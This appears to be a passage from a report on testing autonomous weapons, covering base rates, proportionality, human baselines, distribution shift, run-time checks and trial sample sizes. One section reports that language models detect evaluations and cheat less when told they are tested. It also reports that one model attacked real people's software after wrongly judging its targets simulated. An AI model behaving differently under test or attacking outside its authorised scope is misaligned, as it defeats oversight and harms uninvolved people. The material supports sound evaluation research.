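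A speaker in Arcadia Cognerati's podcast episode *Culture Doesnt Matter* recalls that DARPA's incoming leaders thought URSA had proved its point. Without published error rates, outsiders can't check this. Even a perfect detector of hostile intent would not establish who is a lawful target, because a resident who hates the soldiers and refuses to obey their robot is still a civilian unless he takes a direct part in the fighting.

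### When fighters are rare

Even when testers know both error rates, the mix of people in a trial can make a weapon look much safer than it would be in war. Suppose a weapon fires at 95 per cent of the fighters it meets and 5 per cent of the civilians. The share of its attacks that hit fighters is:

fighters × 0.95 ÷ (fighters × 0.95 + civilians × 0.05)

| Setting | Fighters present | Civilians present | Fighters attacked | Civilians attacked | Share of attacks on fighters |
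|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 50 | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 95% |
| Village | 10 | 990 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

The software performs equally well in both places, but the village has so many more civilians that even a small error rate means most attacks are on civilians. For 95 per cent of attacks in the village to be on fighters, the weapon could fire at no more than about one civilian in 2,000, and testers would need far more than 50 civilian role-players to demonstrate a rate that low.

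Requiring the weapon to pass a second check before firing could help. If both checks had the same error rates and their errors were unrelated, the share of people attacked in the village who were fighters would rise to about 78 per cent, though the weapon would attack only about 90 per cent of the fighters there. But an unusual coat that causes an error in the first check may well cause one in the second.

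Developers and operators can easily disagree about such a system, because developers look at its 95 per cent detection rate while operators in the village see that it is wrong in five out of six attacks. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) discusses this problem for threat detectors.

Testers can avoid this mistake without filling a range with 990 role-players. They can measure the two error rates separately, using equal numbers of fighters and civilians, then calculate the result for the expected population. This works if the role-players resemble that population and the error rates don't depend on the mix. The mix may matter for software that uses recent observations to classify new ones. It probably matters for people too, because those who expect to shoot are more likely to do so.

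### Why proportionality has no agreed score

Suppose a weapon identifies everyone perfectly and finds a missile launcher beside a house with four people inside. If the launcher is about to fire at a city, destroying it may justify a serious risk to the people inside. If the launcher has broken down and will be out of use for a month, the same attack may be illegal. The two cases differ in the military advantage of destroying the launcher, but the weapon's camera may show the same scene in both.

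Military advantage and human lives can't be measured in a common unit. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give them the same relative weights. Testers could ask ten lawyers to judge each scenario, but if six would allow an attack and four would forbid it, the testers can't fairly mark either answer wrong.

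Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attacker reasonably expected, so testers can't judge it just by counting the dead afterwards. An attacker who expects to kill 50 civilians for a trivial gain breaks the law even if all of them happen to have left. Conversely, Kwik notes that the law tolerates reasonable decisions made without full certainty. Testers also can't average harm across attacks, because restraint in one attack doesn't excuse excessive harm in another.

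Testers can still score the factual estimates that go into the judgement. They can compare the software's count of people near a target with the true number, or its prediction of blast damage with measurements from an empty building. They should report underestimates separately. If the software misses two people at one house and counts two extra at the next, its average error is zero, but the undercount could lead to an attack that a commander would have refused.

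Trial staff can also test whether the weapon obeys a limit. If a commander forbids any attack expected to kill a civilian, the staff can place role-players at various distances from the target and see when the weapon holds its fire. Success would show that the weapon follows the rule, but not that the rule is lawful for every target.

### Safer than which human?

Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that soldiers make mistakes too, so perhaps a machine only needs to make fewer. Whether it does depends on which people an army compares it with, how they were trained, and how much danger they face.

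*Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* (Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of 24 American soldiers and Marines before and after a close-combat course. Each cleared a building with a rifle that fired non-lethal rounds. Inside were an armed attacker, an unarmed but aggressive person and an unarmed, passive one. Seven of the 24 fired on an unarmed person before the training, and none did afterwards. The course included an exercise in which participants fought each other in pairs and took an average of 69 hits each.

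The training may have helped, but the study had no randomised control group, and Biggs and colleagues say it can't establish cause. Participants may have improved because they had done a similar drill before. With only 24 attempts, zero mistakes is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12 per cent. The results also count all 24 participants, although one missed the second drill through illness, according to the methods section. The unarmed role-players had orders to obey every command, so the drill omitted civilians who panic or don't understand.

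For *Heart rate of fire*, Biggs, Jensen and Kelly (2024) recruited 18 adults from the community around an American air base and showed them short videos in a Marine Corps shooting simulator. A non-hostile person appeared in 409 scenarios, and participants fired in 297 of these. They shot at a non-hostile person in 74, which is 25 per cent of the scenarios in which they fired and 18 per cent of all 409.

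An autonomous weapon that wrongly attacked someone in 20 per cent of its runs would compare with these people as follows:

| Human baseline | Runs with a mistaken shooting | How the weapon looks |
|---|---|---|
| Building drill before training | 29% | Safer |
| Simulator, only scenarios with shots fired | 25% | Safer |
| Simulator, all scenarios with a non-hostile person | 18% | More dangerous |
| Building drill after training | 0% | More dangerous |

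Both simulator rows include the same 74 mistakes. The weapon looks safer in one row only because that row excludes the scenarios in which people held their fire, and that restraint should count in the people's favour.

None of these rows would be a fair baseline for a weapon tested in other scenarios. In the simulator study, 25 of the 32 scenarios called for shooting, because the researchers wanted participants to feel a strong urge to fire, so its error rate may be higher than that of soldiers in a village where almost nobody is hostile. An army should test soldiers and the weapon in the same scenarios, and choose soldiers with the training it would actually give them.

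### Could autonomy reduce civilian harm?

CNA recommends that states compare the rates of mistaken engagements by autonomous and other weapons in war. It attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, and argues that requiring a human to pull the trigger would not prevent such mistakes. If autonomous weapons have a lower rate, using them might count as a feasible precaution. CNA suggests starting where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as underwater. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* makes the stronger claim that responsibly designed weapons will comply with the laws of war and make the use of force more ethical.

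CNA's evidence shows plenty of room for improvement, but it doesn't show that machines would provide it. A machine in Kunar would have had no fear of another attack, but it might still have mistaken a sickle for a rifle. In Uruzgan, imagery analysts had reported children in the convoy, but their report never reached the troops who made the decision. Software that passed on the warning might have prevented the attack without controlling any weapon.

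Human performance can also improve. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan planned operations more carefully and studied normal civilian activity before attacking. Civilian casualties fell over time, without apparently making the missions less effective, according to CNA. A weapon that looked safer than soldiers in 2008 might have looked worse than them a few years later.

Critics object to more than the error rate. Human Rights Watch argues that machines lack the human judgement the law requires, and the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A better trial score is relevant to the claim that such weapons will kill more civilians, but not to the objection that it is wrong to leave the decision to kill to a machine.

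A lower error rate may not spare civilians if the weapon leads to more attacks. If soldiers make 100 attacks with a 5 per cent error rate, 5 attacks are mistaken, whereas 1,000 attacks by autonomous weapons with a 2 per cent error rate would include 20 mistaken ones. A trial that measures only the error rate per attack doesn't show how many more attacks there would be, so the army would have to estimate this from how commanders plan to use the weapon.

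Weapons that share software may also repeat an error, as in Kwik's clothing example, where several platoons have similar incidents during a month-long operation. Kwik argues that armies can't foresee every failure but can greatly reduce repeat failures if units report incidents and commanders respond quickly. Testers could rehearse that process by planting a known error in the software of several drones and timing how long the units take to notice it, tell each other and stop using the drones near civilians.

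The fairest comparison would include soldiers who use the same software as an aid. An army could run the same scenarios with soldiers alone, with soldiers who receive the software's warnings, and with the weapon acting alone. If the weapon made fewer mistakes than unaided soldiers but more than soldiers who received warnings, that would be a reason to give soldiers the software and leave the decision to fire with them.

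## What if the battlefield differs from the test conditions?

Testers can use a weapon's error rates on a range to predict what it will do in a village only if those rates stay the same. A change of surroundings or weather can multiply the error rates, and the software may still report the same confidence.

### How a recogniser depends on its training data

A target recogniser is a program that labels the objects in an image. Engineers usually train it on thousands of pictures that people have labelled. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring its guesses closer to those labels. Nobody specifies which features identify a tank, so the program relies on whatever features distinguished tanks from other objects in those pictures. These may be the turret or the tracks, but may also be a dark shape on pale ground.

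One public example comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage with AI. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 per cent success rate in the Philippines. The people in the Philippine footage walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

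Weather and season also change how targets and their surroundings look. Snow covers tracks and softens edges, bare trees hide less than trees in leaf, and a low sun casts shadows that can look like part of a vehicle. Maven's algorithms performed poorly in snow in Ukraine, and also on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Surrogate trials will tend to miss the problem with damaged tanks, because the harmless fire they use doesn't wreck any vehicles.

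New equipment can matter as much as a new place. If each pixel of an image covers 10 centimetres of ground, a 7-metre tank is 70 pixels long. If a replacement camera's pixels each cover 30 centimetres, the same tank is only about 23 pixels long, and the details the program relied on may disappear.

### Confidently wrong

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program that had performed well under perfect conditions. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, but its stated confidence was 90 per cent.

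The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each change reduced accuracy. Simpson said "maybe" when giving the figure, so it is probably rough. He was describing a test with a different sensor, not combat, though Air Force Times later described the figure as accuracy in "real conditions".

Simpson blamed the training data, which is hard to improve. According to Defense One, armed forces may have many overhead images but very few from other angles, and pedestrians and streetlights are easier to photograph than Russian or Chinese missiles. Synthetic images can fill some of the gaps.

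The Air Force hasn't explained how its program calculated confidence, but a common method can easily produce this kind of error. The program gives each label it knows a score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

confidence in a label = e^(score of that label) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

Suppose a program has three labels and gives an object scores of 5 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for tractor. Its confidence in "tank" is 94 per cent. A snow-covered shed resembles all three much less and gets scores of 1, −2 and −3. The confidence in "tank" is still 94 per cent, because it depends only on the differences between the scores. Without a label for "something else", the program can't classify the shed as none of the three.

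Engineers can calibrate a program's confidence scores so that it is right in about 90 of every 100 cases where it reports 90 per cent. But they calibrate it on a particular set of images, and the calibration may fail in other conditions. An army that lets a weapon fire only when the program reports at least 90 per cent confidence might expect no more than 10 wrong labels in 100. If the program performed as badly as the one Simpson described, about 75 in 100 would be wrong.

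### Weighting errors by conditions

The error rate in the field is an average over the conditions that the weapon meets:

field error = sum over all conditions of (share of encounters × error rate in that condition)

Suppose a recogniser mislabels 2 per cent of objects in clear weather and 30 per cent in snow.

| Setting | Encounters in clear weather | Encounters in snow | Calculation | Error rate |
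|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 95% | 5% | 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% | 3.4% |
| Winter campaign | 40% | 60% | 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 30% | 18.8% |

The error rate in the campaign is more than five times that on the test range, although the software is identical. An army that knows both rates can calculate this before it launches anything. If the test report gives only the 3.4 per cent average, a commander cannot recover the two rates from it.

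Each weather condition's share should be calculated from encounters with possible targets, not from days. If heavy snow grounds the drones, snow will make up a smaller share of encounters than of days. If the enemy moves its vehicles mainly in snow because drones see less then, snow will make up a larger share of encounters than of days.

If nobody has tested a condition, there is no error rate for it to use in the formula. Suppose 60 per cent of encounters in the campaign happen in snow, 30 per cent in clear weather and 10 per cent in smoke, which was not tested. Snow and clear weather together contribute 18.6 percentage points to the overall error rate. Smoke could add between 0 and 10 points, so the overall rate lies between 18.6 and 28.6 per cent.

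Conditions also occur together, and six kinds of terrain, five of weather, four seasons, five camera angles and three states of damage make 1,800 combinations. A recogniser may work from above in snow and at low angles in summer, but fail at a low angle in snow. Most of the combinations are likely to remain untested, and the Department of Defense warns that opaque software leads to "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

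### Maven against soldiers

The best-known figures on snow are from 2024. Nordot, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time. Maven could do so close to 60 per cent of the time, falling to 30 per cent in snow. Air Force Times gives almost the same numbers, but for objects in general, and says accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

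Snow probably makes identification harder for soldiers too. A fair comparison would need their accuracy in snow, which neither account gives. The figures also measure only how often the software recognised something that was there, not how often it reported something that wasn't. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, a weapon searching 20 square kilometres would have about 200 false targets to reject.

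Maven, the US military's target-detection software, has improved since 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that in Somalia that year, it labelled clouds as flying school buses and more than half of its detections were wrong. On another occasion, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. American forces used it to pass Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in a day, and every US military service now uses it. However, the number of targets passed on measures how much people use the software rather than how accurate it is.

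Much of the improvement seems to have come from rebuilding the software for each new place. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, and in 2021–22 Project Maven cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. This suggests that Maven's engineers learned to adapt their software quickly, but it doesn't show that an algorithm built for one theatre now works in another.

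Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the Swedish trial at Karlskoga, Scaleout's software located a vehicle to within 2 metres in winter fog, though on a single range. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective for large offensives in which targets aren't camouflaged. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Russian trucks now have zebra stripes, which are unlikely to appear in training data. None of these sources gives a newer score for identifying tanks in snow. The 60 and 30 per cent figures date from Maven's performance around 2024, so they are a poor guide to the best current software.

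### When the software changes

The weapon can change even if the battlefield stays the same. Suppose engineers retrain the recogniser on thousands of winter images. Its error rate in snow falls from 30 to 10 per cent, but in clear weather it rises from 2 to 4 per cent, because the adjustments for snow disrupted some of what the recogniser had learned before.

| Setting | Old version | New version |
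|---|---|---|
| Range, 5% snow | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Winter campaign, 60% snow | 18.8% | 7.6% |

The update greatly improves the weapon's performance over the campaign but makes it slightly worse in clear weather. If the army reports clear-weather trials from before the update alongside snow trials from after it, the report will show 2 per cent errors in clear weather and 10 per cent in snow, but no version of the weapon has both error rates.

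Repeating every live trial after every update would be impractical. The engineers who flew the X-62A could update an agent within hours, much less time than a serious trial takes. Engineers can reduce the retesting by separating the parts of the software that choose and attack targets from the rest. The Department of Defense lists such code isolation among its recommended methods. If an update changes only the operator's map display, and the engineers can show that the display can't affect targeting, the old evidence about targeting still applies.

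When the recogniser itself changes, engineers can run both versions on the same 10,000 stored images and check every image they label differently. This takes little effort and catches many new faults, but not all, because the stored images come only from the old version's flights. If the new version turns left where the old one turned right, the camera will record different images.

A weapon can go out of date even if it never changes. The enemy may buy new trucks, or a building may become a school while the weapon's map still shows a barracks. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes gradual loss of performance after deployment as one of the problems that older weapons rules don't address.

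### When the software recognises a test

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have begun to direct weapons, as in a demonstration by the American company Scout AI. This adds another difficulty, because a capable model may detect that it is in a trial.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee these systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

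A model that notices a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes noticing a test from changing behaviour because of it, which matters more to a tester. Anthropic reported that readings of the model's internal state linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts. But cheema finds the wording unclear and notes that the company says little about the direction or size of the effect.

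A small experiment gives some idea of how much software's behaviour can change when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. But if a weapon's software behaved this way, a trial that it recognised would understate its misconduct by a factor of almost five.

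*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions that a model might behave better in a test to improve its chances of deployment or to avoid further training that would change it. Testers don't need to know why a model behaves differently in and out of tests to measure the difference.

Mistaking a real battlefield for a simulation could be worse than the opposite mistake. During an AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recreation of the situation, in which the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.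 The paper reports similar results in models from other companies. A model that has been through thousands of simulated battles might likewise treat a real village as one more simulation, though nobody has shown this for a weapon.

No published trial appears to have examined whether an AI system that directs weapons behaves differently when it recognises a test. The models in these experiments were doing computer tasks, often with time to write out their reasoning, so the results may not apply to weapons. A simple image recogniser doesn't reason about tests, but it may come to rely on the same clues, such as the laser harnesses that only role-players wear.

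Surrogate trials contain many clues that the weapon is being tested. The weapon may report that it carries marking rounds, its position may match a well-known test range, and the simulated enemies may transmit radio codes. Testers could measure the effect of the first clue with paired runs. The software would receive the status messages of a live warhead in one run and those of a training round in the other, with harmless equipment on board both times. If mistaken engagements are more common with the live-warhead messages, the ordinary trial results are too favourable. If the rates match, the testers have ruled out an effect from that clue but not from the others.

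### Testing at sites the developers haven't seen

The simplest defence against distribution shift is to test the weapon at a held-out site, one that contributed nothing to its development. For example, engineers with images from five sites can train five versions of the recogniser, leaving out a different site each time, and test each version on the site left out of its training.

| Site | Error when its images were in the training data | Error when engineers left it out |
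|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 4% | 7% |
| Desert | 3% | 9% |
| Forest | 4% | 15% |
| Town | 6% | 21% |
| Snowfield | 3% | 33% |
| Average | 4% | 17% |

A test with new pictures from familiar sites would give a figure of about 4 per cent. The right-hand column is a better guide to a sixth site, which might be as easy as the farmland or as hard as the snowfield. Another 10,000 pictures from the same five sites would make each figure more precise, but the army would learn almost nothing from them about the sixth.

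A held-out site loses its value once developers start tuning the software to do well there. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon trained on images from many environments but tested only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning to the European results could make it worse in the tropics, even though its training data included them. An independent test team should therefore keep some sites secret and replace them from time to time. The team should also score the weapon's attacks, not only its labels, because CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) says technical scores "may not correlate directly to operational performance".

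An army can use this method only in places it can reach. It may have desert and forest to test in, but it can seldom test in the city it expects to fight over, among the enemy's vehicles.

### Stopping an attack outside the envelope

An army that can't test everywhere can restrict where it uses the weapon. The operating envelope (the approved places, times, targets and conditions) could exclude snow. In the winter campaign above, that would reduce the error rate from 18.8 to 2 per cent, but the weapon could not be used in 60 per cent of its encounters. Commanders who are losing may find that restriction hard to accept.

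Narrow limits on use also make it easier for people to notice when the software is wrong. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues that if command software is used narrowly enough, operators still have a good intuition of what the results should look like. The argument is weaker for an autonomous weapon, since there may be nobody looking at the result before the weapon attacks.

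The weapon itself has to check that it is operating within the approved conditions. A run-time check is a separate program or device that monitors the mission and blocks an attack outside those conditions. Checks on position, time, height and camera angle are fairly easy to build. Checking that snow covers less than a tenth of the image is harder, and checking that the scene resembles the training data is harder still. One way to check resemblance is to measure how far the image's features lie from those of the training images and block the attack if the distance is too great. The check shouldn't rely on the recogniser's own confidence, which may stay high in unfamiliar conditions.

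No such check is perfect. Suppose one blocks 90 per cent of snowy scenes and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of clear ones. Of 1,000 encounters in the winter campaign, it lets through 60 in snow and 380 in clear weather. At the earlier error rates, about 26 of these 440 would be labelled wrongly, or 5.8 per cent. Without the check, 188 of the 1,000 would be labelled wrongly, or 18.8 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the snowy scenes the check misses are no harder than the rest. If the check and the recogniser have similar weaknesses, those scenes may be the hardest to label correctly. If the recogniser mislabelled 60 per cent of them, there would be about 44 wrong labels among the 440, or 9.9 per cent. A check that uses a different sensor, such as a thermometer or a radar, is less likely to fail when the camera does.

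Testers need to test the check as well as the weapon, by taking the weapon outside its envelope and seeing whether the check stops the attack. These tests should include jamming and false position signals. Testers also need to find out what the weapon does after an attack is stopped. A circling drone can fly home, but a missile two seconds from impact may have no safe place to divert to.

### Testing again after acceptance

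The Department of Defense's recommended methods include testing after acceptance. It makes sense to retest after a software update or a change of sensor, theatre, season or enemy equipment. An army can also run the recogniser on a real battlefield with its weapon disconnected, then compare its labels with what people later find out. This avoids most of the artificial conditions of a test range without letting the software attack anyone.

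The comparison requires accurate human judgments. If soldiers identify tanks correctly only 84 per cent of the time, some of their disagreements with the software will be their own mistakes. Agreement can also be misleading. Kraus quotes an officer who described approving Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Approvals given that quickly are weak evidence that the software was right, so testers should have people who haven't seen its labels check a sample of cases slowly.

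A small local test can reveal a large shift in performance, but not a small one. On 50 local images in the Philippines, Maven's models would have got about 35 right at their Afghan success rate, but only about 15 at the rate they actually achieved there. If an error rate rose from 2 to 4 per cent, the average number of errors in 50 images would rise only from one to two, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

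## How many trials are enough?

A test on fifty images can detect a large increase in a weapon's error rate. Showing that the rate is very low takes a much larger test, because a weapon with a higher rate could still make no errors in a short trial.

### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose a weapon makes a mistaken engagement in a fraction p of the encounters where it could make one. If the encounters are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely, the chance of getting through n of them without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. A weapon that errs 1 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 encounters cleanly, so 100 clean encounters can't rule that rate out. Testers usually want the chance to be 5 per cent or less:

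(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, n is roughly 3/p. Conversely, after n error-free trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

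*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends the rule especially to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because none of their patients has had a complication.

A weapon with an error rate of exactly 1 per cent still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a 299-run test. If its maker can take the test ten times and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 40 per cent. Developers can also tune a system to pass, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) takes into account. They can do this most easily by making the weapon fire less readily.

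The test can also fail weapons that meet the standard. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the permitted one. If the limit is 1 per cent, a weapon with a failure rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. An army would need about 1,950 runs, with up to 12 failures allowed, to give that weapon an 80 per cent chance of passing without relaxing the standard.

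### How large are real trials?

Documented live trials are much smaller than this. None of the events below was designed to measure mistaken engagements, so the last column gives the strongest conclusion each could have supported if no mistaken engagements had occurred.

| Event | Runs | Upper limit after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Auterion's live-fire swarm in Florida | 3 strikes | 63% |
| Reported battlefield test near Bakhmut | 10 drones | 26% |
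| Search-and-rescue robots | 16 missions | 17% |
| X-62A flights for DARPA's ACE programme | 21 flights | 13% |
| HAVE HEAT intercepts | 27 intercepts | 11% |

The Bakhmut figures come from *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which describes a single test two years earlier in which Ukrainian drones reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. The drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, so the test could hardly have shown whether they would spare anyone.

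Live runs are scarce because each one requires safety precautions. In the search-and-rescue trial reported in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), staff checked every robot and cleared the course before each run. A safety observer followed each robot, ready to press an emergency stop. Smaller uncrewed weapons might permit quicker trials. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test-safety policies to such systems, because their risks to human life differ from those of crewed systems.

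Self-driving cars would need even more testing. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that human drivers cause at most about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres, and considers limits for automated driving that are 20 to 1,000 times lower. Showing that a car meets even the least strict limit would take about 15 billion kilometres without a fatal accident.

### Runs that resemble each other

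All these numbers hold only if the runs are independent. But 300 runs in one mock village, with the same role-players in the same clothes, have a lot in common. If the software recognises those people as civilians in the first run, it will probably do so in most of the others. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that robot trials may also be correlated because they share equipment or operators, or because the robot runs continuously.

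Statisticians call a group of similar runs a cluster. They measure the resemblance with a correlation, r, which is 0 if runs in the same cluster are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always give the same result. With clusters of size m:

effective number of runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

For 300 runs in three clusters of 100, with r = 0.1, the divisor is 10.9 and the effective number is about 28.

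| Arrangement, with r = 0.1 | Total runs | Effective runs | Approximate upper limit if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 sites, 1 run at each | 300 | 300 | 1% |
| 30 sites, 10 runs at each | 300 | 158 | 2% |
| 3 sites, 100 runs at each | 300 | 28 | 10% |
| 3 sites, 1,000 runs at each | 3,000 | 30 | 10% |

Another 2,700 runs at the same three sites add the equivalent of only two independent runs. The effective number can't exceed 3 ÷ 0.1, or 30, however many runs the testers make there. Medical educators face the same problem when they test a course on whole classes, and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* advises that the number of clusters typically matters more than their size.

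*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations between 0 and 0.20, but no comparable figure for weapons trials appears to be public. A trial with no errors can't supply one, because it can't show whether errors cluster. Testers could instead measure something that varies from run to run, such as the distance at which the software recognises a person. This would be only a rough guide, because errors may cluster more strongly than distances do.

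Testers can make runs less alike. The search-and-rescue researchers forbade operators from discussing the course with each other, and weapons testers could change the role-players, clothes and time of day between runs. Analysts can also account for the similarity afterwards. *LEAF* (2026), a robot benchmark, has three versions of each of its 40 tasks. It groups the versions of each task when comparing models, instead of treating all 120 runs as independent. The two best models succeeded at the first attempt in 50 and 47.5 per cent of runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

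### Spreading runs across conditions

An autonomous system could easily meet billions or trillions of combinations of conditions, according to the Department of Defense. A designed experiment uses a small, balanced selection of them. For example, testers can study three conditions with four of the eight possible combinations:

| Combination | Weather | Camera angle | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | High | Moving |
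| 2 | Clear | Low | Parked |
| 3 | Snow | High | Parked |
| 4 | Snow | Low | Moving |

Each setting appears twice. Comparing the first two combinations with the last two gives an estimate of the effect of snow, because camera angle and movement balance out. The same runs also give estimates for the other two conditions.

The drawback is that the testers cannot separate some causes. Suppose the weapon errs only in combination 4. The cause could be snow with a low angle, snow with a moving vehicle, or a low angle with a moving vehicle, since none of these pairs occurs in any other combination tested. The testers would need more runs to find out which.

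Thirty well-chosen runs can cover every pair of conditions, such as snow with a low camera angle, in the 1,800 combinations of terrain, weather, season, camera angle and damage mentioned earlier. Covering every group of three conditions would take at least 150 runs. Test sets like these are good at finding faults, but one run per combination can't show how often a fault occurs. If testers spread 300 independent runs evenly over 30 combinations and see no failures, they can claim an upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate for that mix. Each combination gets only ten runs, so the limit for any single one is 26 per cent.

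The Department of Defense advises testers to start with large batches of cheap tests, then use the expensive ones where there is most to learn. A live run adds little if testers already know the outcome. Targeting a known weakness also makes it easier to confirm a repair. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) describes a bug that appears in 1 per cent of test runs. A programmer would need 458 clean runs to be 99 per cent sure that a fix had made a difference. With a targeted test that triggers the bug 30 per cent of the time, 13 clean runs would be enough.

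### Stopping early

In a zero-failure test, the army can stop at the first error. A weapon that errs in 5 per cent of runs will fail after about 20 runs on average, which saves most of the cost of testing it, but a good weapon still has to complete all 299 runs.

A sequential test is more forgiving. Suppose an army wants to accept weapons with an error rate of 0.1 per cent and reject those with a rate of 1 per cent. The testers keep a score, starting at 1, that shows how much better the lower rate explains the results than the higher one:

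- after a clean run, multiply the score by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009
- after an error, multiply it by 0.001 ÷ 0.01, or 0.1

Evaluators accept the weapon if the score reaches 19 and reject it if the score falls to 1/19, which limits the chance of either wrong decision to about 5 per cent. A weapon that makes no errors passes after 326 runs. One error adds about 254 runs, and two errors within the first 180 runs lead to rejection. This test takes slightly longer than the zero-failure test for a perfect weapon, but it is much less likely to reject a good one. The zero-failure test would reject a weapon with an error rate of 0.1 per cent about a quarter of the time.

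*Physical AI* describes a sequential test that compared robots' control software in 10 to 50 trials and reduced the number of trials by up to 32 per cent. An army shouldn't expect the same reduction when it tries to show that errors are very rare, because that is a different task. It also has to choose the stopping rule in advance. If testers keep checking an ordinary 95 per cent confidence limit and stop when they like the result, the limit no longer provides 95 per cent confidence.

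### Counting earlier evidence

Engineers often know something about a product before they test it. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. The formula for independent pass-or-fail runs gives 22, so the lower figure must depend on extra assumptions.

Bayesian statistics makes such assumptions explicit. The analyst starts with a prior, which states how plausible each error rate is before the new trial, and updates it with the results. A common choice is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), because updating it only requires addition:

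Beta(a, b) + k errors and c clean runs → Beta(a + k, b + c)

Beta(1, 1) treats every error rate as equally plausible. If the weapon has already completed 2,000 clean runs in simulation and the analyst trusts them fully, the prior for the live trial becomes Beta(1, 2001). An analyst who trusts them less can count each simulated run as a tenth or a hundredth of a live one. That choice can matter more than the live trial itself:

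| Weight of each simulated run | Upper limit after 20 clean live runs | Upper limit after 20 live runs with 1 error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.23% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.01 | 7.0% | 11% |
| 0 | 13% | 21% |

In the top row, the weapon made an error in one of 20 live runs, yet the analyst still reports a limit of 0.23 per cent. If the simulation had no smoke and the live error happened in smoke, this very precise limit, which rests on 2,000 error-free simulated runs, hides the testers' ignorance of how the weapon performs in smoke. With an even more confident prior, one that gives no chance to error rates above 1 per cent, the limit would never rise above 1 per cent, however many errors the weapon made.

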